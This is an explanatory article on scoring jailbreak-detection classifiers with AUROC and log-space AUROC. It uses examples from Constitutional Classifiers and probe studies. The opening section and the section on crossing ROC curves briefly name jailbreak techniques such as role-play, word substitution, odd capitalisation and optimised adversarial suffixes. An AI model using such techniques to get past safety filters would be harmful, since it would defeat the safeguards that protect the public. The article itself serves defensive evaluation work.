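# Log-space AUROC and other metrics for rare-event classifiers in jailbreak detection

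## Harmful-content filters, thresholds and rare events

Log-space AUROC measures how well a classifier, a program that sorts examples into two kinds, performs when almost no false alarms are acceptable. This condition applies to the filters AI companies use to screen for requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, because nearly all the messages they check are homework, code and email. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless message in a hundred will block far more innocent users than dangerous ones.

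Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around this training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes some simple jailbreaks, such as very long prompts that flood the model and text in odd capitals. Other attackers ask the model to play a role, or replace a dangerous word with an innocent one (one wrote "water" for the nerve agent soman). Training alone works poorly against the better attacks. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, Claude blocked 14% by itself and over 95% with separate classifiers monitoring the conversation.

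### From a score to a decision

Such a classifier takes in text and outputs a number. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models to do this. One scores the user's prompt. After each token (a word or a piece of one) that the main model writes, the other estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If that estimate passes a fixed threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

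A filter can also use the internal activations of the policy model, the model that answers the user, instead of the text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to that system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a probe, a small linear classifier, to do this. The activations are numbers the policy model computes anyway. The probe multiplies them by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the sum to a probability. It also averages over recent tokens, so a single odd word does not trigger it.

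In both designs, a single score above the threshold is enough to stop an answer. The score for a whole exchange is therefore in effect the highest score reached at any point, so a long harmless answer gives the filter many chances to produce a false positive.

The classifier supplies the scores, but people choose the threshold, and the choice matters a great deal. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, gives results at two thresholds for a fast classifier of harmful requests. The test used 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones from a public collection, WildJailbreak. These are the counts that its reported rates imply:

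| | Flagged at 0.3 | Passed at 0.3 | Flagged at 0.2 | Passed at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (2,000) | 1,778 | 222 | 1,910 | 90 |
| Harmless requests (210) | 14 | 196 | 34 | 176 |

A harmful example is a *positive*, and a harmless example is a *negative*. The *true positive rate* (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless examples that it flags. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier flags 1,778 of 2,000 harmful examples, a TPR of 88.9%, and 14 of 210 harmless examples, an FPR of 6.7%. The two rates make up the *operating point*. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 makes the classifier flag more examples of both kinds, which moves the operating point to a TPR of 95.5% and an FPR of 16.2%.

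The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the usual one-number summary of a classifier. This classifier's AUROC is 0.966 out of a possible 1.

*Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are harmful. At the threshold of 0.3, that is 1,778 of 1,792, or 99.2%. This figure is a poor guide to precision in real use, because nine in ten of the test requests are harmful and the *base rate*, the share of real traffic that is harmful, is surely far lower.

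### A million exchanges, a hundred of them harmful

Suppose a filter classifies a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. If its TPR is 80%, it catches 80 of the harmful exchanges and misses 20. The FPR determines how many of the other 999,900 exchanges it wrongly flags.

| FPR | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
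| 0.1% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.05% | 80 | about 500 | 13.8% |

At an FPR of 1%, which would be low in most uses of machine learning, the filter flags about 125 harmless exchanges for every harmful one it catches. Even at 0.05%, roughly six in seven flags are false. For half of the flags to be right, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.008%.

A better TPR barely helps. If the filter in the first row caught all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 80, its precision would rise from 0.8% to 1.0%. Cutting its FPR by a factor of ten raises precision about ninefold. The formula shows why. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on detecting phishing websites, where the same difficulty arises, writes precision in terms of the two rates and the base rate $r$:

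$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot r}{\text{TPR}\cdot r + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-r)}$$

When the fraction $r$ of inputs that are harmful is tiny, false positives far outnumber true positives, and precision is approximately $\text{TPR}\cdot r/\text{FPR}$. Halving the FPR then nearly doubles precision, whether the FPR started at 1% or at 0.1%. Lowering the FPR can improve precision much more than raising the TPR can, because the TPR cannot exceed 100%.

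The example makes two simplifications. The first is that the TPR stays at 80% in every row. A single classifier's TPR would fall as its threshold rose, so the rows are best read as three different classifiers, each with its threshold set to give a TPR of 80%.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is an assumption here. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, precision at an FPR of 0.1% would be about 44%; if only 10 were, it would be 0.8%. TPR, FPR and the ROC curve would stay the same, because each rate is calculated from only harmful or only benign examples. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example with 100,000 hypothetical interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks. If 1% of the interactions are attacks and the defence wrongly intervenes in 1% of the benign ones, precision is 47.6%. If attacks are ten times rarer, the defence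 needs an FPR of 0.1% for about the same precision. The paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates and stating which one a calculation assumes, since operators rarely know the true rate.

At a threshold of 0.3, the *CT0* classifier would catch 89 of the 100 harmful exchanges in the million and flag about 67,000 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch about 7 more and add some 95,000 false alarms. On the test set, the same change caught 132 more harmful requests and flagged only 20 more harmless ones. Everyday traffic would presumably trigger fewer false alarms, because WildJailbreak's harmless requests imitate attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* warns more generally that when benign examples are deliberately difficult, estimating precision in deployment requires an FPR that reflects the deployment's own traffic.

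### Refusal rates in two production systems

Companies can't label a million private conversations by hand, so they use the refusal rate on production traffic, the share of real exchanges that the filter blocks, as a stand-in for FPR. The refusal rate includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones, but it differs little from FPR when harm is rare. In the last row of the table, the filter flags 580 exchanges in a million, a refusal rate of 0.058% compared with a true FPR of 0.05%.

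The two generations of Constitutional Classifiers show what refusal rates a developer has found tolerable. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside attackers was very hard to break, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They chose this setting to see first whether strong protection was possible, and they called the refusal rate impractical. Improved classifiers with a broad scope (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) lowered the rate to about 1.74%. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points over the same model without classifiers.

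That last figure comes from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues presented it as evidence that the system was practical to deploy. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, judged the same figure by a stricter standard, writing that the refusal rate, together with a computing overhead of about 23%, had limited the system's viability.

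The system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* refused 0.05% of queries in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In this deployment, the classifier ran on live traffic without its verdicts reaching users. The paper describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop.

The arithmetic is right, but the two numbers measure somewhat different things. The earlier one is the increase in the refusal rate per conversation when a chemical-weapons filter is added to an unguarded model. The later one is the share of all queries refused, for a different model and a wider range of weapons. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own version of the earlier two-classifier design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final design's refusal rate is about a third lower than that. Two intermediate designs refused even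 less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but attackers found serious vulnerabilities in them more often. Much of the improvement seems to have come before the final design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* had already claimed a tenfold cut in false positives in September 2025.

Both teams first set a tolerable false-positive rate, then accepted whatever TPR the classifier could reach within it. The rest of the ROC curve did not affect their choice of thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while false positives stayed under fixed limits. The tightest limit allowed an increase of 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Cunningham and colleagues generally set thresholds so that a classifier working alone would refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

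### What a false alarm costs

How low the FPR has to be depends on what happens after a flag. The harshest outcome for a user is a block. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a blocked user sees an error message, and the company admits that ordinary content sometimes triggers it. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer begins, including those the biology classifier blocks, to make coordinated attacks on the filters more expensive. It charges only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest.

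False positives also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that they rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so the filter wrongly flags a chemistry student's questions more often than the average rate suggests.

A milder outcome is a switch to a weaker model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added broad classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and sent flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The company said only that these classifiers fired in less than 5% of sessions on average, which is not directly comparable with 0.05% of queries because a session can contain many exchanges. It also said that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic describes this policy as a "safety margin", which means setting a lower threshold so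 that fewer harmful requests get through, even though the filter then also stops requests that are probably harmless.

Users still noticed when Fable flagged harmless requests, even though the consequences were milder. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained in SC Media that it rejected "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Anthropic had at first blocked almost everything in biology, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends that choice, arguing that a single case of misuse could be catastrophic. The same post announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85%. To achieve this, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful content and retrained the classifier, which changes the ROC curve, whereas a new threshold would only have moved the operating point along the old one.

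When a flag leads only to a further check, the user may never notice it. The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the two make the final decision together. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 are referred and about 500 are refused, so about 99% of the referred exchanges go through. Anthropic compares this to passing a request up "to a manager". Because a mistaken referral only uses some extra computing time, a first stage can run at an FPR that would be too high for a filter that blocks exchanges.

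Anthropic also has a monitor that never blocks. After each answer, Claude assesses whether the conversation involved harmful activity, and the result goes to offline review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives the monitor's FPR as 1% and says it finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags. Those rates are close to the first row of the table above, where more than 99 flags in 100 were false. So many false flags would make it unusable for blocking, but in a monitor they add review work and reduce privacy somewhat, since Anthropic may keep the flagged conversations for investigation.

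## Why standard AUROC hides the low false-positive region

The *CT0* classifier has an AUROC of 0.966, but at a threshold of 0.3 it would flag about 67,000 harmless exchanges in a million. Its AUROC can still be high because the metric averages performance over every possible false-positive rate, while a deployed filter can tolerate only the very lowest ones.

### An area and a ranking

Write $\text{TPR}(x)$ for the share of harmful examples that a classifier catches when its FPR is $x$. AUROC is the integral of this function over the whole axis:

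$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(x)\,dx$$

The FPR axis has length 1, so the area equals the average TPR, with every FPR from 0 to 1 counting equally. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and random guessing has an area of 0.5 because its TPR equals its FPR. A real test set gives a finite number of points on the curve. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, joined them with straight lines and added up the areas of the trapezoids underneath.

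AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) uses this as the definition, with no mention of a curve. Ties count as half, as in the calculation that *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

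Here $s^+$ is the score of a harmful example and $s^-$ the score of a harmless one. The 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests in the *CT0* test make 420,000 harmful-harmless pairs. An AUROC of 0.966 means the classifier scores the harmful request higher in about 406,000 of them.

To see why the area and the probability agree, set the threshold at the score of one harmful example. The FPR at this threshold is the share of harmless examples ranked above that example. Averaging this FPR over all the harmful examples gives the share of harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order, and AUROC is one minus this average. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to analyse which mistakes matter for AUROC.

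AUROC became the usual summary for good reasons. It needs no threshold, so it can compare classifiers before anyone has decided how to use them. Bradley pointed out that a single operating point doesn't show whether a small rise in FPR would bring a large rise in TPR, which can make a comparison of two systems ambiguous. AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, because the ROC curve doesn't, and every example contributes to it, whatever its score. When Bradley tested six learning algorithms on six medical data sets, AUROC detected differences between the algorithms better than accuracy did, and he recommended it for anyone who wanted a single number.

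### One hundredth of the axis

FPRs below 1% take up one hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so changes to the curve in that region can change AUROC by at most 0.01. For FPRs below 0.1%, the limit is 0.001.

A classifier that ranks every harmful example below the top 1% of harmless examples, but above all other harmless examples, has an AUROC of 0.99. It catches no harmful examples at any FPR under 1% and all of them above 1%. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, it would flag about 10,000 harmless ones before the first of the 100 harmful ones.

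A high AUROC does put a floor under performance at low FPRs, but a weak one. If the TPR is $t$ at an FPR of $f$, the curve can't be higher than $t$ anywhere to the left of $f$, so the classifier loses an area of at least $f(1-t)$ there. Rearranging gives

$$\text{TPR}(f) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{f}$$

An AUROC of 0.98 therefore guarantees a TPR of at least 80% at an FPR of 10%, but it guarantees no TPR above zero at an FPR of 2% or less. For AUROC alone to guarantee that a filter catches at least 80% of harmful examples at an FPR of 0.1%, it would have to be at least 0.9998.

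The same problem appears in pair ranking when we look at how a single harmful example ranks against the harmless ones. Suppose a new version of a classifier reduces the share of harmless examples that outrank the harmful example from 1% to 0.1%. A filter with an FPR of 0.1% would now just catch it, but its contribution to AUROC rises by only 0.009. If the new version instead reduced that share from 50% to 40%, the contribution would rise by 0.1, about eleven times as much, although any usable filter would still miss the example.

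The same problem arises in detecting other rare events. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of network intrusion detection, where an alarm leads to a costly investigation and the FPR can be at most 0.01%. For such a system, 99.99% of the area under the curve is irrelevant.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected to using AUROC to evaluate membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given example was in a model's training data. They imagined an attack that identifies 0.1% of the training examples with certainty and guesses at random on all other examples. This attack seriously breaches the privacy of the few people whose data it identifies, yet its AUROC is barely above 0.5. A simple real attack, which guesses that an example was in the training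 data if the model's error on it is low, had a higher AUROC but identified no training examples at an FPR of 0.1%. They also noted that FPRs above 50%, where no attack is of practical use, supply more than half of the AUROC. This region supplies at least half of the area for any classifier, because the TPR never falls as the FPR rises.

### Two curves that cross

So far the low-FPR region has only been too small to matter. When two ROC curves cross, AUROC can also pick the wrong classifier.

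Classifier A has the curve $\text{TPR} = 0.8 + 0.2\,\text{FPR}$. This is what results if 80% of harmful examples outscore every harmless one and the classifier can't tell the other 20% from harmless traffic. Classifier B has the curve $\text{TPR} = \text{FPR}^{0.1}$, which starts at zero, climbs steeply and then flattens. The areas are

$$\text{A: } 0.8 + \frac{0.2}{2} = 0.900 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 0.909$$

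By AUROC, B is the better classifier. The curves themselves look like this:

| FPR | TPR of A | TPR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80.0% | 39.8% |
| 0.1% | 80.0% | 50.1% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 63.1% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 79.4% |
| 46% | 89.2% | 92.5% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, both would flag about 1,000 harmless exchanges in the million. A would catch 80 of the 100 harmful ones and B only 50.

B's higher AUROC comes entirely from FPRs above about 16%, where the curves cross. B gains 0.0186 of area over A above that point, which exceeds the 0.0095 that A gains below it and leaves B ahead by 0.009. B's true-positive rate is at most 3.3 percentage points higher than A's, at an FPR of about 46%, where either classifier would flag some 460,000 harmless exchanges. But B's lead extends over 84% of the axis. A leads by at least 17 points at every FPR below 1%, but this adds only 0.0023 of area because the range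 covers just 1% of the axis.

The ranking of real jailbreak detectors can reverse in the same way. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal signals against twelve families of jailbreak. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half harmless and half malicious. Another is a linear probe trained on the same stored prompts. On Meta's Llama-3-8B, MTK had the higher average AUROC, 0.962 against 0.938. But with thresholds aimed at an FPR of 1% on real user prompts, MTK caught an average of 17.4% of attacks, while the probe caught 41.6%. At 5%, MTK was ahead again, by 74.2% to 68.3%.

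The TPRs at 1% FPR are rough because only 500 harmless prompts were available to check the FPR. At the thresholds used, MTK flagged three of them and the probe flagged two. But the gap in TPR is wide, and the order of the two detectors also reversed on Mistral-7B, where MTK had the higher AUROC (0.943 vs. 0.881) but the probe had the higher TPR at 1% FPR (28.6% vs. 16.0%).

On one family of attacks in that study, SAA, MTK comes close to the imaginary classifier that catches nothing and then everything. SAA adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. On Llama-2-7B, MTK's AUROC for SAA was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of these attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The second threshold flags just 11 more of the 500 harmless prompts than the first. The SAA prompts in this test share a single underlying request, so it isn't surprising that their scores bunch together,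 in this case just below the first threshold.

Tehabsim and colleagues compared such results with what AUROC would imply if the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, AUROC determines the whole ROC curve, and an AUROC of 0.942 corresponds to a TPR of about 73% at an FPR of 5.4%. Anyone who infers good performance at low FPRs from a high AUROC is relying on a similar assumption, which the SAA scores are far from satisfying.

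### Small differences that turn out large

Near the top of its scale, AUROC can also make a large improvement look trivial, even when it ranks the classifiers correctly. One example comes from *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), which tried to stop individual words from setting off false alarms in probes. A novelist who asks whether "Neo-Ebola" is a believable name for a fictional disease triggers SWiM, the sliding-window probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. SWiM averages its scores over 16-token windows, but its training puts most of the weight on the few highest-scoring windows.

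The new probe, SC-TopK, is also linear and uses the same 16-token windows. In training, it averages the scores of the eight most suspicious windows, so one high-scoring window is not enough to confidently classify a conversation as harmful. Training also penalizes uneven scores within harmless conversations. Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei worked on both probes.

The main comparison used three open models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and several competing probes. One of the probes was RMAttn, a probe for Google's Gemini models that takes the highest weighted average over any window. The biology domain had two test sets. RT&WC combines about 7,000 harmful examples from the *Constitutional Classifiers++* work with about 11,000 harmless conversations from WildChat. Bio-Conv is a private collection of biological conversations, some of which violate policy. Its harmless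 examples are harder to classify because they share a subject with the harmful ones.

He and colleagues measured AUROC, TPR at an FPR of 1%, and log-space AUROC, which averages the TPR over FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. These are the averages over the two biology sets, in percent:

| Model | Probe | AUROC | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMAttn | 95.81 | 56.50 |
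| | SWiM | 97.40 | 65.35 |
| | SC-TopK | 98.21 | 82.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMAttn | 95.82 | 55.23 |
| | SWiM | 97.02 | 60.87 |
| | SC-TopK | 97.72 | 80.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RMAttn | 97.99 | 73.20 |
| | SWiM | 97.67 | 70.53 |
| | SC-TopK | 98.39 | 84.62 |

On Llama-3.1, replacing SWiM with SC-TopK raised AUROC by only 0.81 percentage points, but it raised log-space AUROC by 16.80 percentage points. The paper calls the second gain a 16.80% increase, although the relative increase is about 26%. The paper also reports a 35.55% gain in TPR at an FPR of 1%. It shows the underlying rates only in a chart and does not specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. Either way, the improvement is large at the low false-positive rates that a filter would use.

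RMAttn trails SC-TopK on Llama-3.1 by 2.40 points of AUROC and by almost 26 points of log-space AUROC. On Qwen3, SWiM trails by 0.70 points of AUROC, less than a third of RMAttn's deficit, but still loses nearly 20 points of log-space AUROC. No fixed factor converts one gap into the other, because how much a small AUROC gap matters depends on where along the false-positive-rate axis it arises.

He et al. also express the AUROC gain on Llama-3.1 as a 31.2% cut in the remaining error, from 2.60 points to 1.79. This makes the gain easier to see and is a sensible way to compare scores near 100%. But the error is still averaged over all false-positive rates (FPRs), so the whole cut could have come from FPRs above 20%.

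### When AUROC is good enough

The two measures rank the three probes in the same order on every model in the table, including Gemma-2, where RMAttn overtakes SWiM. The measures must agree whenever one classifier's curve lies above the other's at every FPR, because the higher curve then has the larger area over any part of the axis, on any scale. *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) states that a medical test with a larger area is better, provided the curves do not cross.

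AUROC values don't show whether two ROC curves cross, so it is necessary to look at the curves. On a plot ten centimetres wide with a linear FPR axis, the region below 1% FPR takes up one millimetre, and a crossing there is practically invisible. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) notes that security researchers often use a logarithmic FPR axis instead.

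McDermott and colleagues defend AUROC on different grounds. They show that correcting any one misordered pair of neighbouring examples raises AUROC by the same amount, whether their scores are high or low. This equal treatment is right when nobody knows yet how a classifier will be used, because there is no reason to care more about one mistake than another. They add that when false positives do more harm than false negatives, and fairness between groups is not a concern, a metric should favour fixing mistakes among the highest scores. These conditions usually hold for filters that block users. The argument therefore supports AUROC for early research on detection methods much more than for choosing a filter to deploy.

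He and colleagues went back to AUROC for some questions. They used it to test whether probes trained only on English recognise harmful intent in other languages, because they wanted to know whether the signal carries over at all and were not choosing a threshold. They did the same with text in five simple ciphers. The probes scored between 57% and 67%, not far from guessing, when the language model couldn't read a cipher, and between 96% and 99% after the researchers fine-tuned the model to read it. AUROC is adequate for a change that large, and its fixed value of 50% for guessing makes the result easy to interpret.

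AUROC is also a steadier estimate than TPR at a low FPR when harmless test examples are scarce. Bradley's formula for the standard error of AUROC, which depends on the AUROC and the number of examples of each kind, gives about 0.004 for the *CT0* test, so 0.966 is fairly precise even with only 210 harmless requests. An FPR of 1% on the same test is about two harmless requests, so the TPR at that rate depends on how those two score. The test is too small to measure an FPR of 0.1%, which would be a fifth of a request.

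The TPR at a single low FPR can therefore be too erratic to replace standard AUROC, as the jump from 11.4% to 100% on SAA also suggests. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered it too noisy and regular AUROC unreliable at low FPRs, so they used log-space AUROC, which averages TPR over only the low-FPR region.

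## How log-space AUROC is defined, computed and read

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham and colleagues define log-space AUROC as the area under the curve of TPR plotted against log-spaced values of FPR. They used FPRs from 0.1% to 10%. They wanted a single number for the trade-off between FPR and TPR across the range they cared about.

They give this definition in words, without a formula. Anyone reproducing a score also has to decide whether to divide the area by its maximum and how to join the measured points of the curve. The formula below divides by the maximum, so a perfect classifier scores 1. Without the division, it would score 2 with base-10 logarithms and about 4.6 with natural logarithms. The formula also treats the measured ROC curve as a staircase that rises only at FPRs where some threshold catches another harmful example.

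### The formula

Let $a$ and $b$ be the lower and upper limits of the range, here 0.001 and 0.1. Log-space AUROC is

$$L = \frac{1}{\ln(b/a)}\int_a^b \text{TPR}(f)\,\frac{df}{f}$$

The only differences from ordinary AUROC are the limits, the $1/f$ inside the integral and the division in front. On a logarithmic axis, a small step $df$ has length $df/f$, so the same step is ten times longer at an FPR of 0.1% than at 1%. The range has length $\ln(b/a) = \ln 100 \approx 4.605$, and dividing by it turns the area into an average. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because changing it multiplies the area and the length by the same constant. The metric is older in drug discovery, where *Advancements in Ligand-Based Virtual Screening* (2025) uses the same normalised integral over the same range.

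Log-space AUROC is the average TPR over FPRs drawn log-uniformly from 0.1% to 10%. Each factor of ten is equally likely, so half of the draws fall below 1%. Ordinary AUROC is also an average TPR, but its FPRs are drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%, so 90% of them are above 10%.

The logarithmic weighting suits rare events because each halving of the FPR nearly doubles precision and covers the same distance on a logarithmic axis.

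The phrase "log-spaced values" suggests approximating the integral by averaging the TPR at many FPRs spaced evenly on the logarithmic axis. With enough points, this gives the same answer as the formula. Cunningham and colleagues trained each classifier on three different orderings of the data and averaged the three scores. Because the formula is linear in TPR, this gives the same number as averaging the three curves at each FPR and scoring the result.

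### A credit for each harmful example

The score can be calculated exactly without constructing a curve. For harmful example $i$, let $f_i$ be the share of harmless examples that score at least as high. Any threshold low enough to flag example $i$ also flags those harmless examples, so $f_i$ is the lowest FPR at which the classifier flags example $i$.

The TPR at an FPR of $f$ is the share of harmful examples with $f_i \le f$. Each harmful example thus adds the same amount, $1/P$ if there are $P$ of them, to the height of the curve everywhere to the right of its own $f_i$. On the logarithmic axis, the distance from $f_i$ to the upper limit is $\ln(b/f_i)$. Adding up these horizontal bars instead of vertical slices gives

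$$L = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} c_i, \qquad c_i = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\ln(b/f_i)}{\ln(b/a)},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. A harmful example earns full credit if the classifier catches it at an FPR of 0.1% or less, and nothing if catching it takes an FPR of 10% or more. In between, each halving of $f_i$ earns another 0.15.

The calculation takes five steps:

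1. Run the classifier on every harmful and harmless example in the test set and record the scores.
2. Sort the scores of the harmless examples.
3. For each harmful example, count the harmless examples with an equal or higher score, and divide by the total number of harmless examples. This is $f_i$.
4. Give the example a credit of 1 if $f_i$ is at most 0.001, 0 if it is at least 0.1, and $\ln(0.1/f_i)/\ln 100$ otherwise.
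5. Average the credits.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless examples and five harmful ones. Each harmful example's credit is shown below, next to its contribution to ordinary AUROC, which is the average of $1-f_i$ when there are no ties.

| Harmful example | Harmless examples scoring as high or higher | $f_i$ | Contribution to AUROC | Credit in log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
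| 2 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.849 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| Average | | | 0.928 | 0.500 |

The classifier's AUROC is 0.928 and its log-space AUROC is 0.50. At an FPR of 1%, it catches the top three examples, for a TPR of 0.60.

Averaging TPR along the curve gives the same result. TPR is 20% between FPRs of 0.1% and 0.2%, 40% up to 1%, 60% up to 5%, and 80% up to 10%. These ranges cover about 15%, 35%, 35% and 15% of the logarithmic axis, so the average TPR is 50%.

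More than four-fifths of this classifier's shortfall from a perfect AUROC comes from the fifth example, which no usable filter would catch. If a new version moved that example from an $f_i$ of 0.3 to 0.11, AUROC would rise from 0.928 to 0.966, but log-space AUROC would stay at 0.50. If it instead moved the third example from 0.01 to 0.001, AUROC would rise by less than 0.002, but log-space AUROC would rise to 0.60.

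### Ties and missing points

The words "equal or higher" in the third step matter when scores tie, for example because a classifier rounds its outputs or gives many inputs its maximum score. Suppose all the harmful examples and 5% of the harmless ones get the maximum score. No threshold can separate these two groups, so the classifier either flags nothing or has an FPR of at least 5%. Every harmful example has an $f_i$ of 0.05, and log-space AUROC is 0.15.

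Software that draws a straight line from the origin to the point at 5% FPR and 100% TPR would report 0.36. That line represents a filter that randomly picks which of the tied examples to flag, and few people would want to deploy one. Ordinary AUROC counts ties as half, which is equivalent to drawing the same line. The choice matters much less on the linear axis, where the area is 0.975 with the straight line and 0.95 without it.

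A different mistake affects small test sets. With only 210 harmless examples, as in the *CT0* test, the lowest nonzero FPR is 1/210, or about 0.48%. A program that starts adding up area at the first measured point inside the range would leave out everything from 0.1% to 0.48%, about a third of the logarithmic axis, so even a perfect classifier would score only 0.66. Extending the curve to the limits of the range, at the height it has there, fixes the error. The credit formula does this automatically, but it can't make up for the data that a small test set lacks.

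### Reading a score

Classifiers A and B from the crossing example, where A's TPR starts at 80% and barely rises while B's starts at zero and climbs steeply, score

$$\text{A: } 0.8 + 0.2\cdot\frac{0.099}{4.605} \approx 0.804 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.1^{0.1}-0.001^{0.1}}{0.1\cdot 4.605} \approx 0.637$$

B has a higher ordinary AUROC than A (0.909 versus 0.900), but A has a much higher log-space AUROC and is the better filter at every FPR in the range.

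Random guessing has a log-space AUROC of about 0.02. Its TPR equals its FPR, so the integral reduces to the width of the FPR range, and the score is $(b-a)/\ln(b/a) = 0.099/4.605 \approx 0.0215$. A score of 0.5, which is chance level for ordinary AUROC, could here come from a classifier that catches half of all attacks at an FPR of 0.1%.

A log-space AUROC of 0.5 could also belong to a classifier that catches nothing below an FPR of 1% and everything above it. Its AUROC was 0.99 in the earlier discussion, and the drop to 0.5 shows how much more weight the logarithmic axis gives to low FPRs. The two classifiers would behave very differently in use despite having the same log-space score.

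The same is true of good scores. Classifier A scores 0.80, but so does a hypothetical classifier that catches nothing up to an FPR of 0.25% and everything above it. The last column below gives the lowest TPR that any classifier with a score of 0.80 can have.

| FPR | TPR of A | TPR with a cliff at 0.25% | Lowest TPR possible with a score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 100% | 43% |
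| 1% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 10% | 82% | 100% | 80% |

The reasoning behind the last column is the same as for the floor that a high AUROC puts under TPR. Let $w$ be the share of the logarithmic axis to the left of $f$, so that $w = \ln(f/a)/\ln(b/a)$. Then

$$\text{TPR}(f) \ge 1-\frac{1-L}{w}$$

At an FPR of 1%, $w$ is one half, and a log-space AUROC of 0.8 guarantees a TPR of at least 60%. An ordinary AUROC would have to be 0.996 to guarantee the same TPR. The guarantee weakens at lower FPRs and disappears at 0.1%, where a filter with a log-space AUROC of 0.8 could catch nothing. Anyone choosing a threshold therefore still needs the ROC curve.

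The score is roughly the TPR at an FPR of 1%, which is the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic axis. The two are equal if the curve is a straight line on that axis. B has a score of 0.637 and a TPR of 0.631 at 1% FPR. The gap is larger for the five-example classifier, with a score of 0.50 and a TPR of 0.60, and larger still for the cliff.

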